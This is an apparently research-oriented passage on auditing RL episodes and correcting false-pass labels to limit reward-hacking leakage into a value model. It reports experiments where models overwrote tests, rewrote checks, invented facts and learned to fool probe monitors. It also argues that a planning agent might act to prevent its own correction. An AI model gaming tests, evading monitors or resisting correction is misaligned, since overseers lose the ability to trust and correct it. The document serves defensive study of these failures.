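Auditing 2 percent of 100,000 episodes gives 2,000 audits, but few of them may fall on the action that matters. If a setup action occurs in 1 percent of the episodes, it appears 1,000 times, and the audit examines about 20 of those episodes. With the earlier setup action, whose true value is 0.1 and whose automated value is 0.9, about 16 of the 20 would be false passes, which is enough to show that something is wrong. The average of the 20 audited labels would have a standard error of about 0.07.

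If the action occurs in only 0.01 percent of episodes, it appears ten times and gets 0.2 audits on average. The chance that reviewers audit none of the ten is $0.98^{10}$, or 82 percent, and the action's average label then stays at 0.9. If they audit one false pass, the corrected average drops to −4.1, which is even further from the true value of 0.1.

Raising the uniform audit rate would be expensive. To have a 95 percent chance of auditing at least one of the ten episodes, the developer would have to audit 26 percent of the whole run, which would cost $2.6 million.

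Exploits this rare may not be unusual in a well-guarded run. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of episodes throughout training, after its developers had cleaned up the environments and removed the reward from hacks they caught. Any single exploit would be rarer. A rare exploit adds little leakage at first, but at the growth rate in the earlier example, it would go from 0.01 percent of episodes to 1 percent in about nine rounds of training.

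### Rules for choosing episodes

A developer can get more from the same 2,000 audits by using some of them on the episodes most likely to have wrong labels. To compare four ways of choosing episodes, suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 episodes contain the setup action, with a predicted value of 0.9, and the rest contain the honest action, with a predicted value of 0.6.

| Rule | How it chooses | Audits of the setup action |
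|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every episode has the same 2 percent chance | About 20, typically between 16 and 24 |
| Stratified | Reviewers audit 2 percent of each group of episodes with similar tasks and predicted values | 20 |
| Uncertainty-based | Episodes with predictions near 0.5 have a higher chance | About 5 |
| Suspicion-based | Half the audits go to the 2,000 episodes that a detector rates most suspicious | About 500 if the detector flags them all, about 10 if it misses them all |

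Whichever rule the developer uses, every episode needs a known, nonzero chance of being audited. In the pilot audit described earlier, 10 of 200 episodes were true successes that the signal had rejected. If reviewers look only for false passes and so never audit failures, those successes keep a label of 0, and the average corrected label is 48 percent instead of 53. Never auditing passes that look legitimate is worse, because any exploit the detector misses then keeps its label of 1, and no later calculation could reveal the mistake.

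The developer must know each episode's chance of being audited because the correction formula divides by it. If a reviewer opens an episode on a hunch and records it as part of a 2 percent random sample, one false pass counts as 50, even if there are no others like it. The developer can still use these episodes to learn what exploits look like, but should leave them out of the corrected average. If the developer decides in advance to audit every episode that meets some condition, those episodes have an audit probability of 1, and the formula uses their audited labels directly.

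How much more often should reviewers audit a risky episode? If $\pi$ is each episode's own audit probability, the earlier variance formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{Y})=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathbb{E}\left[(A-R)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]$$

For a fixed number of audits, the variance is smallest when each episode's audit probability $\pi$ is proportional to the square root of the chance that its two labels disagree. If the labels disagree in 80 percent of one group of episodes and 1 percent of another, reviewers should audit episodes in the first group at about nine times the rate of the second.

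*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to a single budget that covers both cheap predictions and expert labels. The proof requires every item's labeling probability to stay above a fixed minimum. A shared budget makes it easy to check whether an AI auditor is worth its price. Running one on all 100,000 episodes at $1 each would use half of a $200,000 budget. That would leave money for 1,000 human audits instead of 2,000, so each correction would count 100 times instead of 50. For estimating the overall success rate, the AI auditor would be worth its price only if its labels disagreed with the human audits less than half as often as the automated signal does.

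### When uncertainty points the wrong way

Nobody knows the chance of disagreement in advance, so people commonly use a model's own uncertainty instead. For learned exploits, this can be worse than choosing episodes at random. A foresight model fitted to the automated signal predicts 0.9 for the setup action and 0.6 for the honest one, so it is more certain about the setup action. If the audit probability is proportional to the prediction's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, the setup action gets a weight of 0.1 and the honest action a weight of 0.4. Reviewers then audit the honest episodes, whose labels are all correct, four times as often as the setup episodes. Each false pass they find counts almost 200 times, and the noise from the correction is four times as large as with uniform sampling.

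In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same problem in survey data. They estimated how many people approved of a candidate's political messaging, using a model's predictions for everyone and real answers from a limited number. When they trained the model on little data, choosing the people it was uncertain about gave less precise estimates than choosing at random. The model was sometimes confident about people it got wrong. Those people had a tiny chance of selection, so the few who were selected had very large weights.

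Their remedy is to mix the two rules. One version takes a weighted average of the uniform and uncertainty-based probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{uncertain}}+\rho\,\pi_{\text{uniform}}$$

The developer labels a preliminary sample, uses it to estimate how wrong the predictions are for different kinds of item, and picks the $\rho$ with the lowest estimated variance. Because those estimates may be poor, the full method picks the $\rho$ with the lowest worst-case variance over a set of plausible errors. With enough data and good error estimates, the result is at least as precise as either rule alone. In the researchers' tests on survey, census and text data, the mixture was essentially never worse than either rule, and it moved closer to uniform sampling when the preliminary sample was small.

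In the example with the setup action, an equal mixture would raise the expected number of audits from 5 to about 12. The researchers recommend multiplying powers of the two probabilities instead, because that version did best in their tests. For auditing, though, the weighted average has the advantage of guaranteeing every episode at least $\rho$ times the uniform rate, however confident the model is. Neither version solves the problem of rare exploits. If the preliminary sample contains no example of an exploit, the estimated error for those episodes will be low, and the mixture may give more weight to uncertainty.

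### A guarantee for the whole dataset

A developer might prefer to set a limit on wrong labels and let a procedure determine the number of audits. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes one. The developer chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong labels, such as 5 percent, and a confidence level, such as 95 percent. The procedure then produces a dataset that stays within that limit with at least the chosen confidence.

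1. Give every cheap label an uncertainty score.
2. Have experts label a random sample of items.
3. For each possible cutoff, use the sample to calculate an upper limit on the share of the whole dataset that has both a wrong cheap label and an uncertainty score at or below the cutoff.
4. Raise the cutoff until this limit first exceeds the tolerated error.
5. Have experts label every item at or above that cutoff, and keep the cheap labels for most of the rest.

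The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are bad, because the upper limit comes from expert labels. Bad scores only mean that experts must label more episodes. In the worst case that Candès and colleagues describe, the uncertainty scores are low for a group the model always gets wrong and high for a group it always gets right. Experts would then label the whole second group unnecessarily.

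Even with ordinary scores and a tolerated error of 5 percent, experts labeled about 40 percent of the images in a standard collection, and between 72 and 86 percent of the texts in three sets that GPT-4o had labeled. Choosing between GPT-4o and another model for each text reduced the 86 percent to 58 percent. Auditing 40 percent of the run's 100,000 episodes would cost $4 million. An automated signal that made fewer errors than GPT-4o did on those texts would need fewer audits.

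The guarantee also limits only the error rate across all labels, while the foresight model needs accurate labels for the episodes that contain the exploit. If the setup action occurs in 1 percent of episodes and 80 percent of those are false passes, these errors affect only 0.8 percent of all labels. The dataset could meet a tolerance of 1 percent and still teach the foresight model that the setup action is worth 0.9. Running the procedure separately on episodes with that action would prevent this, but only if the exploit is already known.

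### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

The automated signal can be used both to choose episodes and to correct labels afterward, so the benefits of the two steps may overlap. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took collections of AI outputs that people had already judged, hid the judgments, and revealed only those each method selected. They could then compare every estimate with the true average. In the main tests, each method could use a quarter of the judgments.

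Their reference method is stratified sampling, which sorts outputs into ten bins by automated score, has people judge the same share of each bin, and weights the bin averages by bin size. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7 to 62 percent higher in eight comparisons of human preferences. With the bins in place, also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced the error by only a further 1 to 5 percent, even with the best possible linear correction.

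Unequal sampling had larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues used the automated scores to predict where human judgments would vary most and assigned more labels there. This reduced the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by up to 50 percent, and increased it for the other 6, by up to 72 percent. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were almost all close to 1, so that bin got 5 labels instead of 25, even though people had accepted only 77 percent of its answers. Similarly, if a foresight model confidently predicts success for exploits, this method would assign too few labels to them.

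They also adapted the robust method of Li, Zrnic and Candès. It beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but the simple stratified method for only 4. It controls only the expected number of labels and exceeded the nominal budget in about 48 percent of runs.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with an equal share of labels from each of five to ten score bins, and using fewer bins when labels are scarce. They were estimating a system's average score, whereas a foresight model needs a training label for every episode, so a developer still needs the correction formula. But drawing audits from bins requires nothing extra and ensures that the sample includes passes with high predicted values.

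### Evidence from audits during training

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of which episodes to audit, though it trained agents directly on the reward, without a foresight model. It used a weak check that small language models had already learned to game, and ran a stronger check on a limited share of the passes. In the programming task, training compared 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average, so a false pass gained most when few other attempts passed. The researchers therefore audited whole groups of attempts, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. An attempt caught cheating scored as far below an honest failure as a pass scored above one.

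At the start, 24 percent of attempts were exploits. With a budget of a third of all passes, targeted audits reduced exploits to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When groups were chosen at random under the same penalty and budget rule, 36 to 52 percent of attempts were exploits by the end, compared with 53 percent without any audits. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 percent of targeted audits found an exploit, compared with 44 to 46 percent of random ones. Targeted audits also used about half as many labels, because there were fewer passes to check once the exploits had nearly disappeared.

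Targeted audits worked in both runs when they covered 20 percent of passes, but at 10 percent, exploits still made up 40 and 45 percent of attempts at the end. If half of the 100,000 episodes in the earlier example pass, auditing 20 percent of passes would cost about $1 million and auditing 10 percent about $500,000, both far more than the $200,000 for auditing 2 percent of all episodes. A foresight model might need fewer audits, since it can apply what it learns from one audited episode to similar ones, but this experiment did not test that.

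The researchers also tried two methods that weight each audit by its probability, as the correction formula does. On an arithmetic task, both reduced exploits to about 2 percent or less, but the resulting models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits. Auditing every pass came within about two points of the targeted method, so the goal of the weighted methods was sound and the loss came from the noise that random audits add. When the researchers gave groups with fewer passes a higher audit probability, one weighted method recovered most of the loss in a single run.

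These results support targeted audits as a way to push an agent away from exploits it already uses. They are less informative about measuring values, because the targeted rule never audits groups with many passes. The stronger check also took little effort to run and was assumed to be always right, neither of which is true of human review.

### Audit in waves

Since a developer doesn't know at first where the false passes are, it makes sense to spend the budget in stages. With 2,000 audits for 100,000 episodes, one reasonable division is this:

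1. **Random pilot, 500 audits.** Draw episodes at random from the whole run, as in the earlier pilot audit. These audits also supply the first examples of exploits.
2. **Grouping.** Sort the episodes by type of task, automated verdict and predicted value. Merge any group that would get only one or two audits.
3. **Targeted audits, 1,000.** Use the pilot's findings to score every episode for suspicion. Useful signs include steps that resemble a confirmed exploit and a pass on a task where most attempts fail. Give the 2,000 most suspicious episodes a 50 percent chance of audit.
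4. **Random share, 500 audits.** Draw the same share from every group, regardless of suspicion.
5. **Correction.** Calculate each episode's chance of audit across all the waves, and use it in the correction formula.

An episode that nobody suspects then has about a 1 percent chance of audit, so a false pass found among such episodes counts about 100 times, compared with about twice for one in the suspicious group. The random audits therefore add most of the noise. They are still worth keeping when the targeted audits are finding plenty of exploits, because only random audits can find an exploit that the suspicion score misses.

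The right size for the pilot is less clear. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of their labeling budget on one, then used the results to decide where the remaining labels should go. For all 19 question-answering systems, allocating labels by the pilot alone did worse than allocating them by the automated scores. Averaging the two allocations did better than the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of the eight preference comparisons. Averaging also made the usual 95 percent confidence intervals too narrow, so they contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. A developer who wants a trustworthy interval for the false-pass rate can calculate it from the random audits alone.

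If the random share includes a false pass with a low suspicion score, the developer should look for other episodes with the same action and audit several of them before fitting the foresight model. Each such false pass represents about 100 episodes on average, but the real number could be anywhere from one to several hundred.

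## Compare how much leakage each labeling choice removes

After the audits, the developer still has to choose how to turn them into training labels, and this choice can matter more than the number of audits. The earlier example shows how much more. In that example, an honest action truly succeeds in 60 percent of episodes, while a setup action truly succeeds in 10 percent and falsely passes in 80 percent.

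Assume for now that auditors recognize 90 percent of the false passes they examine and never reject a true success. The honest action then has a value of 0.60 under every choice, and only the setup action's value changes:

| Labeling choice | Calculation | Value of the setup action | Leakage in that value | Higher-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use automated labels only | 0.10 + 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Setup |
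| Audit 10 percent and replace only those labels | 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | Setup |
| Audit 10 percent and estimate a correction | 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Honest |
| Audit everything and relabel detected exploits as failures | 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Honest |
| Audit everything and drop detected exploits | 0.18 ÷ 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.29 | Setup |
| Audit everything, but catch this exploit only 20 percent of the time | 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | Setup |

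Replacing labels only where an audit exists removes 9 percent of the leakage, because auditors see a tenth of the false passes and recognize 90 percent of those. The estimated correction uses the same audits but counts each one ten times, so it removes 90 percent of the leakage on average.

A full audit removes the same share of leakage as the correction, with much less noise. If 100 episodes contain the setup action, their average label has a standard error of about 0.04 with a full audit and 0.26 with the correction. In a few percent of such samples, the setup action would still rank first under the correction.

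### Relabel detected exploits instead of dropping them

Dropping episodes with detected exploits distorts the setup action's value, though it seems cautious because the developer no longer trusts those episodes. Of every 100 episodes with the setup action, auditors detect exploits in 72. Dropping these leaves 10 true successes, 8 undetected false passes and 10 plain failures. The agent passes in 18 of the 28 remaining episodes, so the foresight model predicts 0.64.

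Of that 0.64, 0.29 is leakage and 0.36 comes from true successes, which contributed only 0.10 before the developer dropped any episodes. The number of true successes has not changed, but the model now averages them over 28 episodes instead of 100. It has learned how often the agent passes when nobody catches it cheating, but the developer wanted to know how often the setup action leads to real success. Relabeling the 72 exploits as failures, instead of dropping them, keeps all 100 episodes in the average.

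Even if auditors caught every exploit, dropping the exploits would leave 10 successes and 10 failures, so the setup action would score 0.50, five times its true value. With dropping, the honest action ranks first only if auditors catch more than about 94 percent of false passes.

### How good the auditors have to be

With relabeling, they can miss far more. If auditors check every episode with recall $r$, the setup action's value is $0.9-0.8r$. It falls below the honest action's 0.6 when

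$$0.9-0.8r<0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad r>0.375$$

Any recall above 37.5 percent therefore gives the right ranking, although leakage remains until recall reaches 100 percent. For other actions, let $h$ be the honest action's true value, $q$ the setup action's true value and $f$ its false-pass probability. The break-even recall is then

$$r=1-\frac{h-q}{f}$$

This threshold rises quickly as tasks get harder. If honest work succeeded 20 percent of the time, auditors would need to catch more than 87.5 percent of the false passes. If neither action ever led to true success, a single missed false pass would make the setup action score higher.

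Auditors also reject some true successes, which hurts the honest action more because it has more successes to lose. If they wrongly reject a share $w$ of all true successes, the honest action's value becomes $0.6(1-w)$ and the setup action's becomes $0.1(1-w)+0.8(1-r)$. The two are equal when

$$r=0.375+0.625\,w$$

A wrongful rejection rate of 5 percent raises the break-even recall to 40.6 percent, and a rate of 20 percent raises it to 50 percent. Stricter auditors usually catch more exploits and reject more good work. In this example, a stricter auditor increases the honest action's lead if recall rises by more than 0.625 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the wrongful rejection rate.

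How much leakage an audit removes depends on the auditors' recall for the particular exploit. Auditors who catch 90 percent of false passes overall could be catching only 20 percent of one unfamiliar kind that makes up a tenth of them, and 98 percent of the rest. The setup action for the unfamiliar kind would still have a value of 0.74 after a full audit.

### Why overall accuracy is a poor guide

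If the setup action occurs in only 1 percent of episodes, an auditor that misses 80 percent of the cases of this exploit but labels everything else correctly is still 99.4 percent accurate. In that case, the setup action scores 0.74 and ranks first.

Random mistakes do less harm, as the earlier formula for random errors showed. An auditor that is wrong on a random 30 percent of episodes still ranks the two actions correctly, scoring the honest action at 0.54 and the setup action at 0.34.

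The mix of random false negatives and false positives can still affect training. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, a model scored 20.8 when trained without errors. When the two error rates added up to 0.7, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

When the errors are systematic, removing some of them can make training worse. In one arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with errors placed symmetrically around the correct answer only held back the model's progress. A checker with asymmetric errors had a lower error rate, but the model's performance collapsed. This is probably because a model that aims at the middle of a symmetric range is still aiming at the correct answer.

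A judge's overall accuracy is somewhat informative. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with AI judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. But a judge could meet such a threshold and still miss one particular exploit.

### Penalizing and dropping in a real training run

No published experiment compares these labeling choices for a foresight model. The closest studies trained the agent directly, without one.

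In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests` would evaluate its solution. If the model defined its own `run_tests`, that function replaced the real tests. Passing earned a reward of 3.0, and correctly formatted code earned another 0.5.

Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09 percent of attempts. In every run, it discovered the exploit after about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it used the exploit in 79 percent of evaluation attempts. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests.

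The researchers then added monitors to flag suspected exploits and tried two responses. The first subtracted a penalty of 3.0 from the reward for flagged attempts. A flagged exploit then received 0.5, the same as an honest failure with valid formatting, so this resembles relabeling the exploit as a failure. The second, which they call screening, excluded flagged attempts from training, which resembles dropping them from the foresight model's data. They ran each setup three times.

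When the monitor was always right, penalizing detected exploits reduced exploitation to about zero, and dropping them from training reduced it to 0.9 percent. With dropping, exploitation rose gradually during the runs even though no detected exploit contributed to training. The researchers' explanation is that correct solutions that also overwrote the tests still earned reward, so the model kept the habit of overwriting. Dropping has a similar effect on a foresight model's training data. It removes episodes with overwritten tests and a wrong solution but keeps those with overwritten tests and a correct solution.

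The results with imperfect monitors did not follow accuracy:

- **Random mistakes, 90 percent accurate.** With penalties, the three models exploited the loophole in 15 percent of attempts on average. This came from one run in which the exploit became common.
- **Probe, 80 percent accurate.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With penalties, exploitation was 0 percent. With dropping, one run of three learned the exploit.
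- **AI judge, about 50 percent accurate.** Claude Haiku 4.5 had been 67 percent accurate on a test set before training. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against the exploit, but two of the three runs with dropping learned it.

The judge caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of exploits, and its accuracy was low mainly because it also flagged honest work. In the two-action example, an auditor that caught 90 percent of exploits but rejected half of all true successes would give the honest action 0.30 and the setup action 0.13. The honest action correctly ranks higher, but its value is much too low. Models trained with the judge likewise learned less about programming than models trained with the probe or the always-correct monitor.

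Dropping flagged attempts has another weakness when the monitor flags too many. In one run, the monitor excluded nearly every attempt, so the few exploits it missed made up almost all of the model's training data.

The failed run with random mistakes shows why problems the agent can't solve are dangerous. The monitor caught 90 percent of exploits, so an exploit earned on average

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

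An honest failure earned only 0.5, so the model did better by exploiting whenever it had little chance of solving the problem. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the exploit's average reward to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest work more severely when it was wrongly flagged. A foresight model's labels could include a similar extra penalty, but its output would then no longer be a probability of success.

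Each setup had three runs, so one unlucky run can reverse a comparison. The probe's advantage over the more accurate random monitor depends on a single run.

### What changed with more runs

In a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the same three researchers ran each setup ten times and doubled the training to 400 steps. This time, penalties from a probe or an AI judge failed in most runs. The main probe was trained on other examples of deception rather than on this loophole, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

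Monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as the probe and the judge, including one that was only 70 percent accurate. Before training, the probe had been 76 percent accurate and the judge 86 percent. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness and the pattern of its mistakes matter more than its accuracy before training. The model can learn which exploits a judge tends to miss, but it can't learn to predict random mistakes.

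Recall, the share of exploits a monitor catches, may account for some of the gap. A monitor that is randomly wrong 30 percent of the time catches 70 percent of exploits. On examples collected before training, the probe caught 51 percent and the judge 67 percent. When the researchers set monitors to raise fewer false alarms but catch fewer exploits, the penalties did not stop the exploit at all.

Wong and colleagues also compare the rewards for cheating and honest work. With a 90 percent accurate random monitor, an exploit earned 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25 once the model could solve 35 percent of problems. At the start, the model solved only 20 percent, so by the same arithmetic an honest attempt would earn 0.8, the same as an exploit. Exploits should therefore be less attractive on easier problems. Consistent with this, when there was no monitor, all ten runs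 on the hard problems learned the exploit, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest set. This supports the earlier advice to direct audits at passes on tasks where most attempts fail.

The follow-up also tested a task in which the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. A probe for invented facts caught 68 percent of the cases in its test data, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as the model invented facts more often during training. In the two-action example, 30 percent recall would leave the setup action at 0.66, above the honest action, while 68 percent recall would put it at 0.36.

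The follow-up partly reverses the earlier advice on dropping. It recommends dropping detected exploits instead of penalizing them when the monitor is a probe, because penalties taught the model to change the activations that the probe reads. Dropping prevented that change but did not stop all exploitation, and it had no advantage when the monitor was an AI judge. This advice is about how an agent adapts to a monitor, but a foresight model still needs the detected exploits in its data, labeled as failures, or it will overestimate the actions that lead to them.

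### How few false passes can teach an exploit

False passes can also enter through the examples a developer uses to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number puzzle. The model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once, to reach a target such as 57. One file contains the puzzle and another the test. The model returns both files, so instead of solving the puzzle it can change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything.

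The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter training examples. About 1.2 percent of the kept solutions, or nearly 190, were exploits.

Without these examples, two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on the examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose from almost no exploitation to 80 to 90 percent. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. A share of 1.2 percent was enough for some models but not for most.

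The researchers also built sets of 2,000 examples with 5, 10 or 20 percent exploits, to separate the effect of the share of exploits from that of the amount of data. Larger shares usually led to earlier exploitation. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had previously stayed below 20 percent, eventually reached about 80 percent with each of the three sets. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent when trained with 5 percent exploits, well below its level with the larger shares.

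The examples also affected which exploit a model used. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always rewrote the test, whereas a Qwen2.5-3B model that had discovered cheating by itself always changed the target.

A foresight model could learn from a similarly small number of false passes. If nearly every episode where the agent rewrites the test ends in a pass, the model will assign that action a value close to 1, even if those episodes are only 1.2 percent of the total.

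When Khalifa and colleagues removed every exploit from the examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. Dropping exploits works here because fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them. A foresight model, however, estimates how often an action succeeds, so its training data needs to include the failures. A developer who uses the same episodes for both purposes should drop the exploits from the imitation examples and relabel them as failures for the foresight model.

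Penalties during reinforcement learning also worked, bringing exploitation below 20 percent while the model kept improving at the puzzle. A detected exploit still received a reward between 0.25 and 0.75, more than the 0 for a failed test, but the penalties presumably worked because an honest solution received 1. Exploits were easy to detect because every exploit in this environment required changing parts of the files that the model should have left alone. In environments like this, comparing files before and after each episode can catch nearly all exploits without human auditors.

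### When every label is right

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model can learn to exploit tests from examples that contain no exploits. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model had to write a special case for the wrong one to pass every test.

The experiment had three steps:

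1. The researchers generated solutions with an instruction to pass the tests, even by writing special cases. The model did so 28 percent of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept one without a special case, where there was one. An AI judge did the filtering, and a manual check removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and its final code.
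3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples but removed the instruction that had encouraged special cases.

The fine-tuned model wrote special cases more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction during fine-tuning, the model wrote them less often.

Training on the GPT-4o-mini examples increased exploitation in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, removing the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it. Training on honest solutions can therefore still reduce exploitation in a model that already exploits often.

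The researchers' main explanation is that the honest solutions included reasoning about how to pass the tests. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 percent. Fine-tuning taught the model to reason this way without being asked, which sometimes led it to write a special case on new problems. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples, so some of it may come from subtler patterns that only the same model picks up.

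Readers of the post disagreed about what the result means. Some found it unsurprising, because developers already use this procedure to build an instruction's effects into a model, and filtering the final answers leaves those effects in the reasoning. Turner saw the result as evidence that training reinforces whatever thinking produced a rewarded answer. One reader objected that the result supports only the narrower conclusion that a model trained on written reasoning will write similar reasoning. Training on the code without the reasoning would help settle this, and the researchers agreed it was worth testing.

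The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models exploit tests, since developers don't normally encourage exploits and then delete the encouragement. In later work, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), their group found that making the opposite change to the instructions reduces such behavior. The original experiment was small and covered only one kind of coding problem, plus a multiple-choice version of the same task.

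It also involved imitation, which reinforces everything in an example. A foresight model's reward favors a line of reasoning only if the model predicts more success after it than after the alternatives. Whether that happens can depend on how the developer treats detected exploits. Suppose an agent that starts reasoning about special cases goes on to succeed honestly in 40 percent of episodes, exploit the tests in 40 percent and fail in 20 percent. An agent that never considers special cases succeeds in 60 percent and fails in the rest. With perfect audits:

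| Treatment of detected exploits | Value of reasoning about special cases | Value of other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel as failures | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Drop | 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 | 0.60 |

If the developer drops the exploits, the foresight model rewards the agent for thinking about special cases, even though every remaining label is correct. Relabeling them rightly makes that reasoning less valuable, but the agent might then stop writing such thoughts down and still exploit the tests.

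A developer could avoid rewarding the reasoning directly by showing the foresight model only the agent's actions and their results. But the reasoning sometimes reveals the purpose of a setup action that otherwise looks harmless. To find out which matters more, the developer can fit one foresight model with the reasoning and one without, then compare their predictions on audited episodes in which the agent considered an exploit, including episodes in which it went on to do honest work.

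## Keep auditing while the agent trains

Audited labels describe the agent that produced the audited episodes. Training then moves the agent toward whatever the foresight model scores highly, so labels that were good enough at the start can fail later, even if the reviewers work the same way as before.

The auditors in the earlier example catch 98 percent of familiar false passes but only 20 percent of one unfamiliar kind. If an early batch of episodes contains 900 familiar false passes and 100 unfamiliar ones, they catch 882 + 20 = 902 of the 1,000, a recall of 90 percent. The foresight model learns to give the familiar exploits low values, and the agent mostly abandons them. If a later batch of the same size contains 45 familiar false passes and still 100 unfamiliar ones, the auditors catch 44 + 20 = 64 of the 145, and recall falls to 44 percent. Recall would fall further if the unfamiliar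 exploit spread, which is likely because it still earns reward.

The agent also finds the model's ordinary mistakes. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors average close to zero across all 100 actions, but the model overrates its top-scoring action by about 0.125 on average, and the agent learns to choose that action. Errors tend to be larger in situations with few audits, so the top scores will often come from those situations.

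### Exploiting a model fitted to correct outcomes

A value model can fail this way even if its labels contain no false passes. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do household tasks in a text game. The reward came from a value model fitted to the outcomes of 10,000 episodes, and the game determined whether the agent had finished each task. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82 to 70 percent, while the predicted value kept rising. Choudhury also trained several value models on different parts of the data, but their predictions all rose too, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

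Choudhury repeatedly collected fresh episodes from the latest agent, fitted a new value model to the results and resumed training. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9 to 88.1 percent.

This remedy works when the agent has to try an exploit before it can learn to repeat it, because the developer can then label the new behavior and refit the model. An agent that plans ahead is harder to correct. Even if the developer had a perfect reward but could compute it for only a sample of episodes, a model fitted to that sample would still be wrong about some situations unlike any in its data. A capable planner could work out how to reach one of those situations without having tried, and its first attempt might do lasting damage. The planner might also foresee that the developer will correct the model, and act to prevent that.

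MONA weakens the second motive, because a MONA agent gains nothing now from protecting its later rewards, but the agent would still choose an action that the model overrates. The developer could penalize outcomes unlike those in the data, but that would also discourage good new ideas, and the agent could look for outcomes that the novelty detector misclassifies as familiar. Audits happen after the outcome, so actions that could do irreversible harm need a separate check before the agent takes them.

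### How much training the labels can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of this problem. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences between pairs of answers. When the researchers trained a language model against one of these imitations, the imitation's score kept rising, but the original model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the original model's score followed

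$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's behavior has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the early improvement and the later damage. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the effect of collecting new labels and refitting the reward model in $k$ equal rounds. This would add $\beta d\log k$ to the true score and move its peak to $k\,d^*$. With four rounds, the agent could move four times as far before its true score fell. The estimate assumes every round works as well as the first.

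A later paper, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), reports less encouraging results from four rounds with small language models. The gap between the learned and true scores shrank but never closed, and gains diminished after about three rounds. Fitting each new reward model to the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the agent from its original checkpoint each round was safest, because agents that had already exploited a reward model were hard to recover.

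Labeling more of the starting agent's behavior is a poor substitute for labeling the current agent's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that even unlimited labels from the starting agent may not lead to the best agent, because a reward model that can't fit everything will fit the starting agent's behavior best. They gave old labels more weight if the current agent was more likely to produce the same answers, which improved summaries and chatbot answers without new labels. But if a setup action has gone from 1 to 20 percent of episodes, each old audit of it would count 20 times as much, and reweighting can't help if the old audits never included the action.

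There may also be a ceiling on what a fixed set of labels can achieve. In the theoretical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

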